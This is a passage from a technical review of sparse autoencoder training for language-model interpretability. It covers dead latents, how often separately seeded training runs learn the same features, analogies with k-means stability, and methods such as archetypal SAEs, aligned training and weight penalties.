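Restarts should also work for SAEs if they reset dead latents toward the residual, the part of the input that the SAE currently fails to reconstruct. They may need to continue for longer than in Anthropic's early procedure, which stopped after a tenth of training, because the residual can keep changing after that. AuxK already trains dead latents on the residual at every step, so it is closer to a soft update than to a restart.

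Larger batches might also help, since more latents would be active in each step. That could be one reason Anthropic saw more dead latents with small batches.

TransVQ passes its whole codebook through a shared network, which helps when all the data move together. There is less reason to do this with an SAE dictionary, because it is much simpler to set $b_{\text{pre}}$ well at the start.

Freezing the encoder and $b_{\text{pre}}$ near the end of training would keep each latent's value on a given input constant. Finding the best decoder would then be an ordinary regression problem with a fixed target. Freezing wouldn't revive dead latents, and the results on photos of faces suggest that freezing too early could leave them permanently dead.

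A vigilance test could protect established latents from unusual inputs by assigning those inputs to dead latents instead. But an SAE often leaves part of an ordinary input unexplained, so a strict test would quickly use up the dead latents. Loosening the test would leave the established latents with very little protection.

The experiments in *NSVQ*, *Beyond Stationarity* and the CIFAR-10 comparison all used image autoencoders, so they don't test these predictions. SAE researchers have tested resampling and AuxK, but the experiments described earlier don't separate a moving residual from other causes of dead latents. Researchers could separate them by repeating the *NSVQ* stress test on an SAE that starts with almost no dead latents. They would vary the learning rate of the live latents and record how often the active latents change on a fixed set of inputs. If drift matters, faster learning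 should leave more latents dead, and continued restarts should prevent most of the increase.

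## How much do two training runs agree, and why do they differ?

Two SAEs that differ only in their seed can reconstruct activations equally well and still learn partly different dictionaries. Published figures for the share of features that two runs have in common range from 30% to over 90%, depending on the SAE, the length of training and the rule for counting a match. Some of the disagreement exists only because training stopped too early. The rest may arise because training settles in different local minima, as k-means does, or because several dictionaries are equally good, in which case better training wouldn't make the runs agree.

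### Measuring agreement on three features

The order of an SAE's latents is arbitrary, so latent 5 in one run has no special connection with latent 5 in another. To compare two runs, researchers pair up latents by the cosine similarity of their decoder vectors, which is 1 for vectors with the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. Suppose runs A and B have each learned three directions:

| | B1: (0, 0.96, 0.28) | B2: (0, 0, 1) | B3: (1, 0, 0) |
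|---|---|---|---|
| A1: (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A2: (0, 1, 0) | 0.96 | 0 | 0 |
| A3: (0, 0.8, 0.6) | 0.94 | 0.6 | 0 |

Nearest matching pairs each latent in A with the most similar latent in B, even if another latent has the same partner. A2 and A3 are both paired with B1, and all three latents in A have a match above 0.7, the usual cut-off. Starting from B, only two of the three do, because B2's best match is 0.6. One-to-one matching uses each latent once and maximizes the total similarity. It pairs A1 with B3, A2 with B1 and A3 with B2. Only the first two pairs are above the cut-off, so two of the three latents count as shared whichever run you start from.

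The choice makes little difference on real SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the two methods produced nearly identical sets of matched latents. One-to-one matching takes far more time and memory, though. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, reported in a blog post that it took 8 hours and over 300 gigabytes of memory for SAEs with 131,000 latents.

Another common measure is the mean maximum cosine similarity, which averages the best matches without a cut-off. It is 0.97 from A to B and 0.85 from B to A. These numbers mean little without a random baseline, because random vectors have a best match too. In three dimensions, the cosine similarity of two random directions is equally likely to be anything from −1 to 1. The best match among three random directions therefore averages 0.5, and 39% of latents would pass the cut-off by chance. With 16,384 latents in the 768 dimensions of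 GPT-2 Small, the best random match averages only about 0.14, and almost none reach 0.7.

*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports this average, the share of decoder vectors with a match above 0.7, and a stricter count that also requires the encoder vectors to match.

### Thirty percent on Llama 3 8B

Paulo and Belrose (2026) use the stricter count in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They match encoder vectors and decoder vectors separately, and count a feature as shared only if it has the same partner in both matchings, each with a similarity of at least 0.7. According to EleutherAI's post, this cut-off excludes over 99% of the latents for which the two matchings disagree.

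Two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on one layer of the small model Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their features. Two SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared only 30%. In each case, the runs used the same data in the same order and differed only in their initial weights. EleutherAI's earlier post reported 53% for SAEs of the same size on the same Pythia layer, so the exact percentages may depend on details of the setup.

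Across nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in a typical run had no match in any of the other eight. The unmatched share falls as more runs are added, but the curve that best fits this decline levels off above zero, which suggests that some latents would remain unmatched no matter how many runs were added.

Latents with no match in the other run can still be easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model using that description correctly predicted whether the latent was active in a passage 86.5% of the time. The closest available latent in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10.

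On Pythia-160M, Paulo and Belrose found that agreement fell with more latents or a larger $k$ and rose with longer training. The Llama result fits the width trend but is weak evidence for it, because the model also differed. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. Earlier studies of smaller ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 had found that runs shared over 90% of their latents.

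Sharing a seed can make agreement between SAEs look higher than it is. Researchers at Google DeepMind told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. Another group had used those SAEs to match features between neighboring layers, and some of that success may come from the shared starting weights.

### Ninety-six runs on GPT-2

Gerasimov and colleagues measured how often each latent reappears in other SAEs. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents and $k = 64$ on activations from a middle layer of GPT-2. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 had a decoder vector with a similarity of at least 0.7 to that latent's decoder vector. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of them.

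A latent counts as stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. The table compares several types of SAE on the same layer.

| SAE | Active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
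| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |

The trade-off between stability and reconstruction that the paper describes can't fully explain the difference between ReLU and TopK. The ReLU SAE with 91 active latents has many more stable latents than the TopK SAE with 32, even though the two explain almost the same variance. The table also shows a less clear division between stable and unstable latents than the paper's description suggests, because about 38% of TopK latents at $k = 64$ are neither.

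Unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. The automatic descriptions of unstable latents were more often about spelling, such as words that start with "wr". The word "substring" appeared in 39% of descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of descriptions of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively. GPT-5 told the two kinds apart from the descriptions alone with 88% accuracy.

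Unstable latents also contributed much less to the reconstruction. The researchers switched off random groups of latents, using four unstable latents for every stable one to make up for their lower activity. Based on average frequencies, the unstable groups were active about 1.6 times as often in total. Removing them still had only a small effect on the variance explained and on the language model's predictions, while removing the stable groups did far more damage. This might help explain the instability, since training only weakly constrains a latent that hardly affects the loss.

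### Agreement compared with interpretability scores

As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Across a wide range of cut-offs, few latents were stable, but the latents' automatic descriptions could still score highly, as in earlier work. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) similarly reports that SAEs whose encoder or decoder stayed at or near its random starting weights scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. Two SAEs with different frozen random decoders would agree no better than chance, so comparing runs would reveal a failure that the interpretability score does not reveal.

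Agreement between runs doesn't prove that the features are correct. If $k$ is too small, every run may merge the same two features in the same way.

Gerasimov and colleagues also built a new SAE from the decoder vectors that runs agreed on most. They pooled the vectors from several runs, removed near-duplicates, and kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often. After about 2 million tokens of further training, an SAE initialized with these vectors explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. It did slightly better at detecting known concepts with a single latent and at automatic interpretability, but slightly worse on two tests of removing a concept. An SAE initialized with the least reproducible vectors did worse than one initialized randomly and trained for just as long.

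Only a modest number of runs was needed, but each takes as much compute as training an SAE. The further training also made some of the chosen latents less reproducible. Unstable directions therefore seem somewhat useful for reconstruction, even if each contributes little.

### Why 30% and 75% are compatible

The average reappearance rate across latents is the share of latents that have a match in a typical other run. The 75% on GPT-2 and the 30% on Llama therefore both describe pairs of runs, but the two figures come from different SAEs and use different rules for counting matches.

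Paulo and Belrose require both encoder and decoder vectors to match, while Gerasimov and colleagues compare only decoder vectors. The Llama SAE also had eight times as many latents and was trained on a different kind of activation from a much larger model. It is unclear how much each difference contributes. Both groups found that the choice between nearest and one-to-one matching hardly changed their results, so that choice contributes very little.

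If a latent must reappear in nearly every run to count as stable, whether it passes can depend on how many runs are compared. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) trained three SAEs on Pythia-70M and called a latent stable if it had a match in both of the other runs. At $k = 64$, 64% of latents were stable. A latent with a 90% chance of reappearing in any one run has an 81% chance of passing this test. If it had to reappear in at least 95% of 95 comparison runs, its chance of passing would be about 3%.

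### Reconstruction settles long before the dictionary

An SAE's dictionary can keep changing long after reconstruction error stops improving. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained SAEs on a small transformer that does arithmetic modulo 113. Reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the data), but agreement between TopK runs kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs. It leveled off at a mean maximum cosine similarity of 0.73, compared with about 0.30 for random dictionaries.

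On one layer of Pythia-410M, Liu varied the number of latents from 1.3 to 10 times the effective rank of the activations. With enough training, agreement between runs reached 4.3 to 4.7 times the random level at every size. The random level is only about 0.1 in 1,024 dimensions, so the average best match was probably around 0.5, which is below the usual cut-off.

Liu also found a case where high agreement was misleading. Resampling dead latents raised the similarity to 0.888 at epoch 10, but the similarity later fell below that of runs without resampling. This may be because resampling pointed latents in different runs at the same badly reconstructed inputs. The latents would then match because they copied the same data, before either run had learned anything from it.

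*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports an even larger gap in SAEs trained with limited computation on a stored set of activations. Reconstruction could appear to have converged while the similarity of decoder vectors between runs was still within 1.5% of the random level. Longer training raised this similarity faster than it raised agreement in when the latents were active and what they did, so the paper recommends checking all three. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* that researchers should routinely report agreement between runs alongside reconstruction.

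The amount of distinct data also affects agreement. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on a small share of the activations with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. On Gemma-2-2B, a BatchTopK SAE trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed nearly as well as the reference but shared only 2% of its features with it, by Paulo and Belrose's rule. One trained on 50 million tokens shared 29%.

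For two thirds of the latents in the 5-million-token SAE, the encoder and decoder matchings gave the same partner. A shared partner is weak evidence that the two latents mean the same thing. In one such pair, from a ReLU SAE, one latent responded to medical words and the other to mathematical expressions and code. The two runs also probably started from the same weights, because two of the paper's three example pairs have the same latent number in both SAEs, which would be extremely unlikely by chance. The reported agreement may therefore be higher than it would be between runs with different seeds.

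Longer training doesn't seem to remove all the disagreement. In Gerasimov and colleagues' TopK SAEs on GPT-2, the share of unstable latents had leveled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

### Different starts, different splits

Clustering researchers had studied the same problem in k-means. Von Luxburg (2010), in *Clustering stability*, reviews work that measures how much two clusterings differ after matching their clusters one-to-one to agree as well as possible. Some researchers also divided this difference by the difference found on data with no clusters, for much the same reason that Liu uses random dictionaries.

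Von Luxburg distinguishes two sources of instability in clustering. Cluster boundaries can jitter because each run sees a slightly different sample, or the algorithm can jump to a different local minimum because it started from a different point. The main SAE studies give every run the same data in the same order, so the disagreements between runs are more like jumps.

Jumps are common when there are more code vectors than clusters. For example, the inputs 0, 2, 10 and 12 form two clusters. With three code vectors, k-means settles at 0, 2 and 11 if two of them start in the left cluster, and at 1, 10 and 12 if two start in the right. The two results have no code vector in common, but both have a total squared error of 2. If we move the last input from 12 to 14, the first start leads to 0, 2 and 12, with an error of 8, and the second leads to 1, 10 and 14, with an error of 2. Neither solution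 can turn into the other, because k-means never moves a code vector across the gap.

*How the initialization affects the stability of the k-means algorithm* (Bubeck, Meilă and von Luxburg, 2009) proves a version of this for data from two well-separated bell curves on a line. With two code vectors, one starting near each center, k-means always finds the two clusters. With three, it splits whichever cluster two of them started in. If the extra vector is equally likely to start in either cluster, two runs disagree about half the time.

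They conjecture that the same holds for more clusters, as long as each one starts with at least one code vector. With fewer code vectors than clusters, k-means can be stable or unstable depending on small details of the data. Von Luxburg warns that the conclusions apply to around 10 clusters rather than 100, and an SAE with thousands of latents is far outside that range.

### Does the splitting account fit SAEs?

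If SAEs behave like k-means, agreement should fall once there are more latents than features, because different runs would split different features. Paulo and Belrose's results on width fit this prediction, but Gerasimov and colleagues found mixed results when they compared SAEs with 16,384 and 65,536 latents at nine sites in three models. The wider SAEs had a smaller share of stable latents at seven sites but a larger share of unstable ones at only five. The unstable share rose from 6% to 47% in one layer of Pythia-160M but fell from 22% to 9% in an early layer of GPT-2.

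Incomplete training could also explain why wider SAEs often agree less. With $k$ fixed, quadrupling the number of latents makes each one active a quarter as often on average, so it learns from fewer inputs. In Liu's experiment, the apparent effect of width disappeared with enough training. It is also unclear whether any of these SAEs have more latents than the model has features. If they have fewer, the clustering theory makes no firm prediction.

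Lim and colleagues found that latents were more likely to reappear in other runs if they were crowded, meaning that they had a high average similarity to their ten nearest neighbors in the same SAE. This is the opposite of what we would expect from splitting, which should also leave unstable latents close to one another because the pieces of a split feature would point in similar directions. Crowding alone separated stable from unstable latents with an AUROC of 0.82, where 0.5 is chance, while usage frequency reached only 0.61.

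A latent in a crowded region might have more chances of an accidental match, so Lim and colleagues also compared when latents were active. At $k = 64$, a stable latent's activations had a median correlation of 0.90 with those of its match, but a correlation of at most 0.03 with those of its second-best match. The matches therefore seem to be real. Lim and colleagues suggest that crowded regions contain important concepts that every run uses many latents to represent. These results don't rule out splitting, but they suggest that runs often split those concepts in the same way.

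### Several equally good dictionaries

Ghosh and colleagues prove that two training runs will converge to the same features if, among other conditions, training approaches the lowest possible loss and all dictionaries with that loss contain the same features. Two rival explanations for seed dependence are that training gets stuck in local minima above that loss, and that dictionaries with different features can reach it.

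Two runs could differ because a concept varies in two dimensions. Three decoder vectors 120 degrees apart can reconstruct any point in their plane using at most two of them at a time, with positive activations. Rotating all three by 60 degrees works equally well, but each new vector then has a cosine similarity of only 0.5 with the nearest old one. Under the usual cut-off, none of the vectors match, although both sets describe the same plane.

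Gerasimov and colleagues found some evidence for this on GPT-2. The decoder vectors of unstable latents had an effective rank of 59% to 65% of the 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for stable latents. The main directions spanned by the unstable latents in one run also captured those in other runs well. However, these shared regions have roughly 450 to 500 effective dimensions, so finding the same region in every run is a much weaker result than finding the same plane would be.

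They also tested the idea on artificial data with 100 features in 32 dimensions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 in nearly every run, while latents for the 20 reappeared only about 25% of the time. The researchers attribute this to each run learning a different basis for the plane. But two latents count as a match at a similarity of 0.7, which allows an angle of about 45 degrees on either side, or a quarter of the circle. If each run's 20 latents had pointed in random directions within the plane, a latent would have had a match more than 99% of the time. Many of the learned latents must therefore have been bunched together or pointed partly out of the plane.

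This objection doesn't apply to the results on GPT-2, because accidental matches are much rarer in higher dimensions. About 1,600 of the 16,384 latents were unstable. If they were spread at random, a shared region of about 25 dimensions would be enough to leave most of them without a match in another run.

The effect of $k$ also supports this account. When $k$ is too large, mixed features can reconstruct the input just as well, so a larger $k$ should leave more equally good dictionaries. Agreement fell as $k$ rose in all three studies that varied $k$. In Lim and colleagues' SAEs, the stable share was 64% at $k = 64$, 56% at $k = 128$ and 3% at $k = 256$. The last figure is low partly because 69% of that SAE's latents were dead, but only about 16% of its live latents were stable. Clustering theory doesn't cover the effect of $k$, because k-means has one winner per input.

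The reappearance rates suggest that both accounts may be partly right. If each run reached one of two equally likely solutions, as in Bubeck and colleagues' example, a latent found in only one of them would be missing from all of eight other runs with probability 1/256. A few alternatives like these could explain the latents that reappear in some runs but not others, but not the 35% of latents that Paulo and Belrose found in only one of nine runs, or those that Gerasimov and colleagues found in almost none of 95 runs. Such rare latents require an enormous number of alternatives. A free choice of basis easily provides that many, but a loss with a very large number of local minima could too.

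## Which changes to training make runs agree more?

Tying the dictionary to the data, linking each latent's encoder to its decoder, and penalizing large weights all raise the measured agreement between SAE training runs. But runs can agree without finding the same features independently, for example because they started from the same dictionary, or because most latents died and the comparison leaves those out. It is still unclear whether reviving dead latents raises agreement by itself, since most methods that change the number of dead latents also change something else.

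### Better starts, restarts and consensus

Clustering researchers have three standard ways to deal with disagreement between k-means runs, one of which is to choose better starting points. Bubeck and colleagues want every cluster to start with at least one code vector, and point out that this rarely happens when the starting points are randomly chosen inputs, unless there are very few clusters. With equal-sized clusters and as many code vectors as clusters, the chance is 50% for two clusters, 22% for three and 0.04% for ten. K-means++ improves the odds by spreading the starting points out. But if there are more code vectors than clusters, which clusters the extra ones split is still random.

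Another is to run k-means many times and keep the result with the lowest distortion. In the rectangle example from the first section, k-means ends with a distortion of either 0.25 or 1. If both are equally likely, the chance that all ten of ten runs end in the worse solution is 1 in 1,024. Restarting doesn't help choose between equally good solutions, though. For the inputs 0, 2, 10 and 12 with three code vectors, both solutions have an error of 2, and someone who sees only the one that was kept wouldn't know about the other.

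Restarts also help less as the number of separate choices grows. Suppose a dictionary has 100 places where a run finds the better of two local solutions half the time, and all matter equally. A typical run gets 50 right, and the best of ten runs gets about 58. Two researchers who each keep the best of ten would agree on about 51% of the places, compared with 50% for single runs. An SAE has thousands of latents, so keeping the best run would probably improve agreement very little.

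Consensus clustering combines the runs instead. It records how often each pair of inputs falls in the same cluster, then groups the inputs that are often together. If the two three-cluster solutions for 0, 2, 10 and 12 are equally common, 0 and 2 share a cluster in half the runs, as do 10 and 12, but 0 and 10 never do. So the consensus can recover the two real clusters even though every run produced three. But two consensus results, each built from many runs, can agree closely even when single runs don't, so a stable consensus doesn't show how much the runs vary. It also keeps any error that all the runs share. The dictionary that Gerasimov and colleagues pooled from several SAEs has the same strengths and weaknesses.

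### Archetypal SAEs

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, keep the dictionary close to the data. They first run k-means on the activations, which gives a fixed set of centroids $c_j$. Each decoder vector is then a weighted average of centroids plus a small correction:

$$d_i = \sum_j W_{ij}\,c_j + \Lambda_i, \qquad W_{ij} \ge 0, \quad \sum_j W_{ij} = 1, \quad \lVert \Lambda_i \rVert \le \delta.$$

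Training changes only the encoder, the weights $W$ and the corrections $\Lambda$. With centroids at $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$, weights of 0.75 and 0.25 give the vector $(1.5, 0.5)$. No weights can give $(3,-1)$, because it lies outside the line segment between the centroids. An ordinary SAE has no such limit, so its decoder vectors can point in directions unlike any real activation.

The experiments used 32,000 centroids and four training runs per method. The table shows results on the image model DINOv2. Agreement is the average cosine similarity after one-to-one matching. Convex NMF is an older method that also builds its dictionary from averages of the data.

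| Method | Agreement | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Archetypal SAE with corrections | 0.93 | 89.3% |
| TopK SAE | 0.54 | 89.5% |
| ReLU SAE with L1 | 0.71 | 83.9% |
| Convex NMF | 0.93 | 55.5% |

Fel and colleagues take a score of about 0.5 to mean that half the concepts reappear when the seed changes. But the score is an average, so it would be the same if every latent had a match at 0.5, below the usual cut-off of 0.7.

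They also prove a limit on how far apart two archetypal dictionaries without corrections can be, but it is too loose to explain the high agreement. When both runs use the same data, the limit is $2\sqrt{n}\,\lVert A \rVert_F$, where $n$ is the number of latents and $\lVert A \rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared lengths of the activations. For a million activations of length 1, this allows matching decoder vectors to be about 2,000 apart, although two averages of such activations can never be more than 2 apart.

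### Agreement from a shared start

Brzozowski and Chung (2026) offer a simpler explanation in *Ablating Archetypes*, which is that the runs' dictionaries are identical before training begins. In the published design, every run uses the same centroids and starts each decoder vector exactly on one of them. The runs differ in their initial encoders and in the order of their data.

Runs that share a starting point can agree perfectly on a poor result. If every k-means run on the rectangle starts with code vectors near the top and bottom, every run ends with the worse of the two solutions. The runs agree only because of how someone chose to initialize them.

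Brzozowski and Chung therefore distinguish stability, meaning that runs agree at the end, from stabilization, meaning that runs with different starts move closer together. To test for stabilization, they trained SAEs with 4,096 latents and $k = 20$ on Pythia-160M and measured the distance between dictionaries (one minus the average best cosine similarity) throughout training. Ordinary TopK SAEs started far apart and ended at 0.17. Archetypal SAEs with random starting dictionaries went from 0.88 to 0.35, while those with the usual shared start stayed at about zero throughout.

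In a second test, they gave an ordinary TopK SAE the same k-means start. The distances in this table come from one-to-one matching and a different training setup, so they aren't comparable with those above.

| SAE | Starting dictionary | Distance, DINOv2 | Distance, Pythia-160M | Variance explained, Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | random | 0.433 | 0.200 | 93.7% |
| Archetypal | shared k-means | 0.243 | 0.170 | 75.8% |
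| TopK | shared k-means | 0.068 | 0.112 | 91.4% |

When both types of SAE had a shared start, runs of the ordinary SAE agreed with each other more than runs of the archetypal SAE did. This is strong evidence that the archetypal constraint isn't needed for the agreement.

Their claim that the constraint slows convergence is less well supported. If the random starting weights were spread over all 4,096 centroids, each weighted average would have started close to the overall mean, an unusually poor starting point. They also used far fewer centroids than Fel and colleagues and didn't tune the settings, which might explain why their archetypal SAEs reconstructed so much worse. The image test covered only photos of rabbits, and the language test covered only one layer of one model.

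The archetypal SAEs shared one set of centroids, even when their starting dictionaries were random. A stricter test would rerun k-means with a new seed for each SAE. K-means with thousands of code vectors can settle in many local minima, so some of the disagreement between SAEs might reappear as differences between their centroids.

Brzozowski and Chung also object to measuring cosine similarity on activations with a large mean, because all the centroids then point in somewhat similar directions. The average similarity between different centroids was 0.36 on Pythia-160M and 0.30 on DINOv2, and fell to about zero after they subtracted the mean. Fel and colleagues say they standardized their activations, which would also remove the mean, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public code. The large mean can't explain the results of the two tests, since both used centered activations.

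Archetypal SAEs may still be useful for other reasons. Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects and measured how accurately the best latent for each type of object detected it. Average accuracy was 94% to 96% for archetypal SAEs with corrections and 81% to 83% for TopK, depending on the image model. Brzozowski and Chung dispute only the claim about agreement.

Other comparisons between runs raise the same question. Lim and colleagues changed the starting weights but kept the data in the same order, which they note probably made their runs easier to match. Mutual Feature Regularization, a method from 2024, trains several SAEs together and encourages them to learn similar features. Agreement within a group is partly what the method trains for, so a fair test would compare SAEs from separately trained groups.

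### Aligned training

*Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) requires the dot product of each latent's encoder vector $e_i$ and decoder vector $d_i$ to be exactly 1. Suppose a single latent with no bias has to reconstruct the input $x = \alpha d$. Its value must be $\alpha$, but the encoder gives $e \cdot x = \alpha\,(e \cdot d)$, so the reconstruction is exact only if $e \cdot d = 1$.

To enforce this, they train an unrestricted vector $v_i$ and compute the encoder vector from it:

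$$e_i = v_i + \frac{1 - v_i \cdot d_i}{\lVert d_i \rVert^2}\, d_i.$$

The aligned condition is weaker than tied weights. Suppose two features lie along $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. With tied weights, the first feature's latent scores 0.6 when only the second feature is present, at strength 1. The encoder vector $(1, -0.75)$ also satisfies the aligned condition for the first latent, and its score for the second feature is zero.

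In ordinary ReLU SAEs with 4,096 latents, about 20% of the latents were dead. Aligned training reduced this to almost none on both Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, without resampling or an auxiliary loss, and improved reconstruction. It also reduced dead latents in TopK and BatchTopK SAEs with about 65,000 latents. Tied weights reduced them too, but made reconstruction worse. Aligned training doesn't guarantee that a latent will stay alive, since a very negative bias could still keep it from activating.

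Aligned TopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B also agreed more across seeds. The gap appeared early and lasted throughout training, but the researchers show it only in a plot and don't state its size. They argue that runs can reach different dictionaries because of a freedom to rotate, which linking the encoder to the decoder removes. But if several latents describe a plane, rotating all their encoder and decoder vectors together leaves every dot product between them unchanged, so the alignment condition can't determine which of these equally good dictionaries a run will learn.

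A more likely benefit of aligned training is that it prevents latents whose encoder and decoder are nearly unrelated. Many latents in ordinary SAEs had encoder-decoder dot products near zero, and in one SAE, latents with higher dot products tended to have closer matches in a second, larger SAE (a correlation of 0.65). Aligned training changes the number of dead latents, reconstruction and agreement at once, so these results don't show whether having fewer dead latents raised agreement.

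### Weight regularization

*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* tests a penalty on the sum of the squared encoder and decoder weights. The decoder vectors have a fixed length of 1, so the penalty shrinks only the encoder weights.

For TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M, the share of live latents that passed the strict test for both encoder and decoder rose from under 2% to about 35%. The average best match between decoder vectors rose from at most 0.32 to about 0.7. But at $k = 40$, the penalty left only 1,699 of 16,384 latents alive. By these figures, the number of shared latents rose from at most about 330 to about 600, which is proportionally a much smaller gain than the rise in their share.

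The penalty probably keeps a latent that drops out of the top $k$ from getting back in. Outside the top $k$, the latent gets no gradient from the reconstruction error, while the penalty continues to shrink its encoder vector, so it becomes less and less likely to be selected again.

The researchers suspect that most of the benefit comes from finding a suitable dictionary size, and that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 latents might learn similar features, but they left that comparison for future work. Their unpenalized SAEs were also a weak baseline, since Lim and colleagues got an average best match of 0.79 with no weight penalty when they trained SAEs with 8,192 latents on the same layer of the same model.

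The paper's experiments on handwritten digits come closer to separating the causes. Without any penalty, tied initialization and fixed-length decoder vectors raised the share of decoder vectors with a match above 0.7 from 4% to 48%. Adding the squared penalty lowered this to 43%, but raised the share that passed the strict test from 2% to 13%. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights raised the share passing the strict test to 14%. With that penalty, the share was almost the same for live latents as for all latents, which suggests that few had died and that agreement can rise without many latents dying.

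The researchers also found that adding a latent's decoder vector to the model's activations changed the model's text in the expected way in 13.0% of samples with the penalty, compared with 6.3% without it. The 13.0% figure excludes 115 of the 300 penalized latents they sampled, because those had no valid description. If we count them as failures, the rate is 8.0%.

### The case for a consistency standard

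Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that ordinary SAEs can already agree well. After 500 million tokens, TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on Pythia-160M reached an average absolute cosine similarity of 0.80 after one-to-one matching. The researchers chose the settings that gave the highest agreement for each type of SAE, so this score shows what careful tuning can achieve, not what a typical pair of runs would score.

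Similarity varies widely between latents. The 127 rarest matched pairs had an average similarity of 0.51, while the 33 most common had 0.96. The score partly reflects meaning. A language model rated how similar the descriptions of matched latents were on a scale from 1 to 10, and its ratings averaged 8.3 for pairs with a similarity above 0.58 and 1.7 for the least similar pairs.

Song and colleagues also give a theorem on when runs should agree. If no two different codes with $k$ active latents can produce the same activation, and training reaches zero error on enough suitable data, the dictionary is unique apart from the order and scale of its vectors. A concept that varies within a plane can break the first condition, because three vectors in a plane can produce the same point in more than one way. The theorem also assumes about $10^{200}$ inputs for an SAE with 16,384 latents and $k =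 32$. It shows that agreement is possible in principle, but not how much to expect from a real SAE.

In a small artificial test with 16 features and 16 latents, TopK recovered the true features with an average similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for ReLU with an L1 penalty. This conflicts with Paulo and Belrose and with Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that L1 SAEs agreed more than TopK. Song and colleagues also found TopK more consistent on Pythia-160M, but their L1 SAEs had many latents that were almost never active, which lowered the average. Brzozowski and Chung mention dead latents as a possible reason for part of the conflict.

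Training one TopK dictionary to work at several values of $k$, as HierarchicalTopK does, can also raise agreement. In Gerasimov and colleagues' tests on GPT-2, 72% of HierarchicalTopK's latents were stable, compared with 52% for ordinary TopK at $k = 64$, but the variance explained fell from 89.2% to 87.6%. Lowering $k$ to 32 in ordinary TopK raised stability less and reduced the variance explained more.

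One objection to requiring consistency is that an SAE's description can be useful without being the only one. Song and colleagues accept single runs for exploration, but want measured agreement between runs behind claims about safety or causes. Barez and colleagues recommend reporting dead latents, duplicates and stability across seeds, while describing SAE features as one valid approximation rather than the true features. Barez and colleagues' standard seems more defensible, because archetypal SAE runs with a shared starting point would score well if agreement were the only measure.

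### Does reviving dead latents raise agreement?

Dead latents can lower the average match between runs. Suppose live latents have an average match of 0.85, and dead ones have 0.15 because they are still close to their random starting directions. If 30% are dead, the average over the whole dictionary is 0.64. Reviving them would raise this average even if the latents that were already alive didn't change. Researchers can remove this effect by also reporting agreement among live latents.

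Much of the disagreement between runs doesn't come from dead latents. In Lim and colleagues' SAEs with $k = 64$, only 0.17% of latents were dead, but 36% weren't stable. At $k = 256$, most latents were dead and the live ones agreed far less, but the change in $k$ could explain the lower agreement.

Liu compared runs with and without resampling and found that resampling raised agreement only early in training. This comparison comes closest to changing only the treatment of dead latents, but it isn't a pure test because resampling also determines where the revived latents start.

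Other methods change more than the number of dead latents, and the results point in different directions.

| Change | Dead latents | Agreement | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned training | fell to almost none | rose | encoder and reconstruction |
| Weight penalty on Pythia-70M | rose to about 90% | rose among survivors | encoder lengths and effective dictionary size |
| Raising $k$ from 64 to 256 | rose from 0.17% to 69% | fell | number of active latents |

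Runs trained with Group Bias Adaptation agreed more than TopK runs but usually less than L1 runs, and the method also adjusts the thresholds of live latents. Mean-centering provides indirect evidence that preventing deaths can help. On artificial data, it raised the average similarity between true features and their best-matching latents to 0.97. Two latents that each have a similarity of 0.97 to the same feature must have a similarity of at least 0.88 to each other. But centering also changes how live latents start training, and real features may not have a single correct direction.

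The effect of reviving latents probably depends on whether the dictionary has more latents than the data has features. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 latents on data with 80 features. The best latents matched the true features with an average similarity of 0.95, but two runs agreed at only 0.77 because each run used its extra latents differently. Reviving a dead latent in such an SAE could add another arbitrary choice, much like an extra code vector in k-means. If the dictionary is too small, the revived latent could instead learn a missed feature, though different runs might still choose different features.

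To measure the effect directly, researchers could train pairs of SAEs with different seeds and vary only the weight of the auxiliary loss, which trains only dead latents. They would then measure agreement over the whole dictionary and among the latents that never died. If agreement rose only over the whole dictionary, the revived latents would account for the gain. If it also rose among the latents that never died, reviving dead latents would have made the others more reproducible too.
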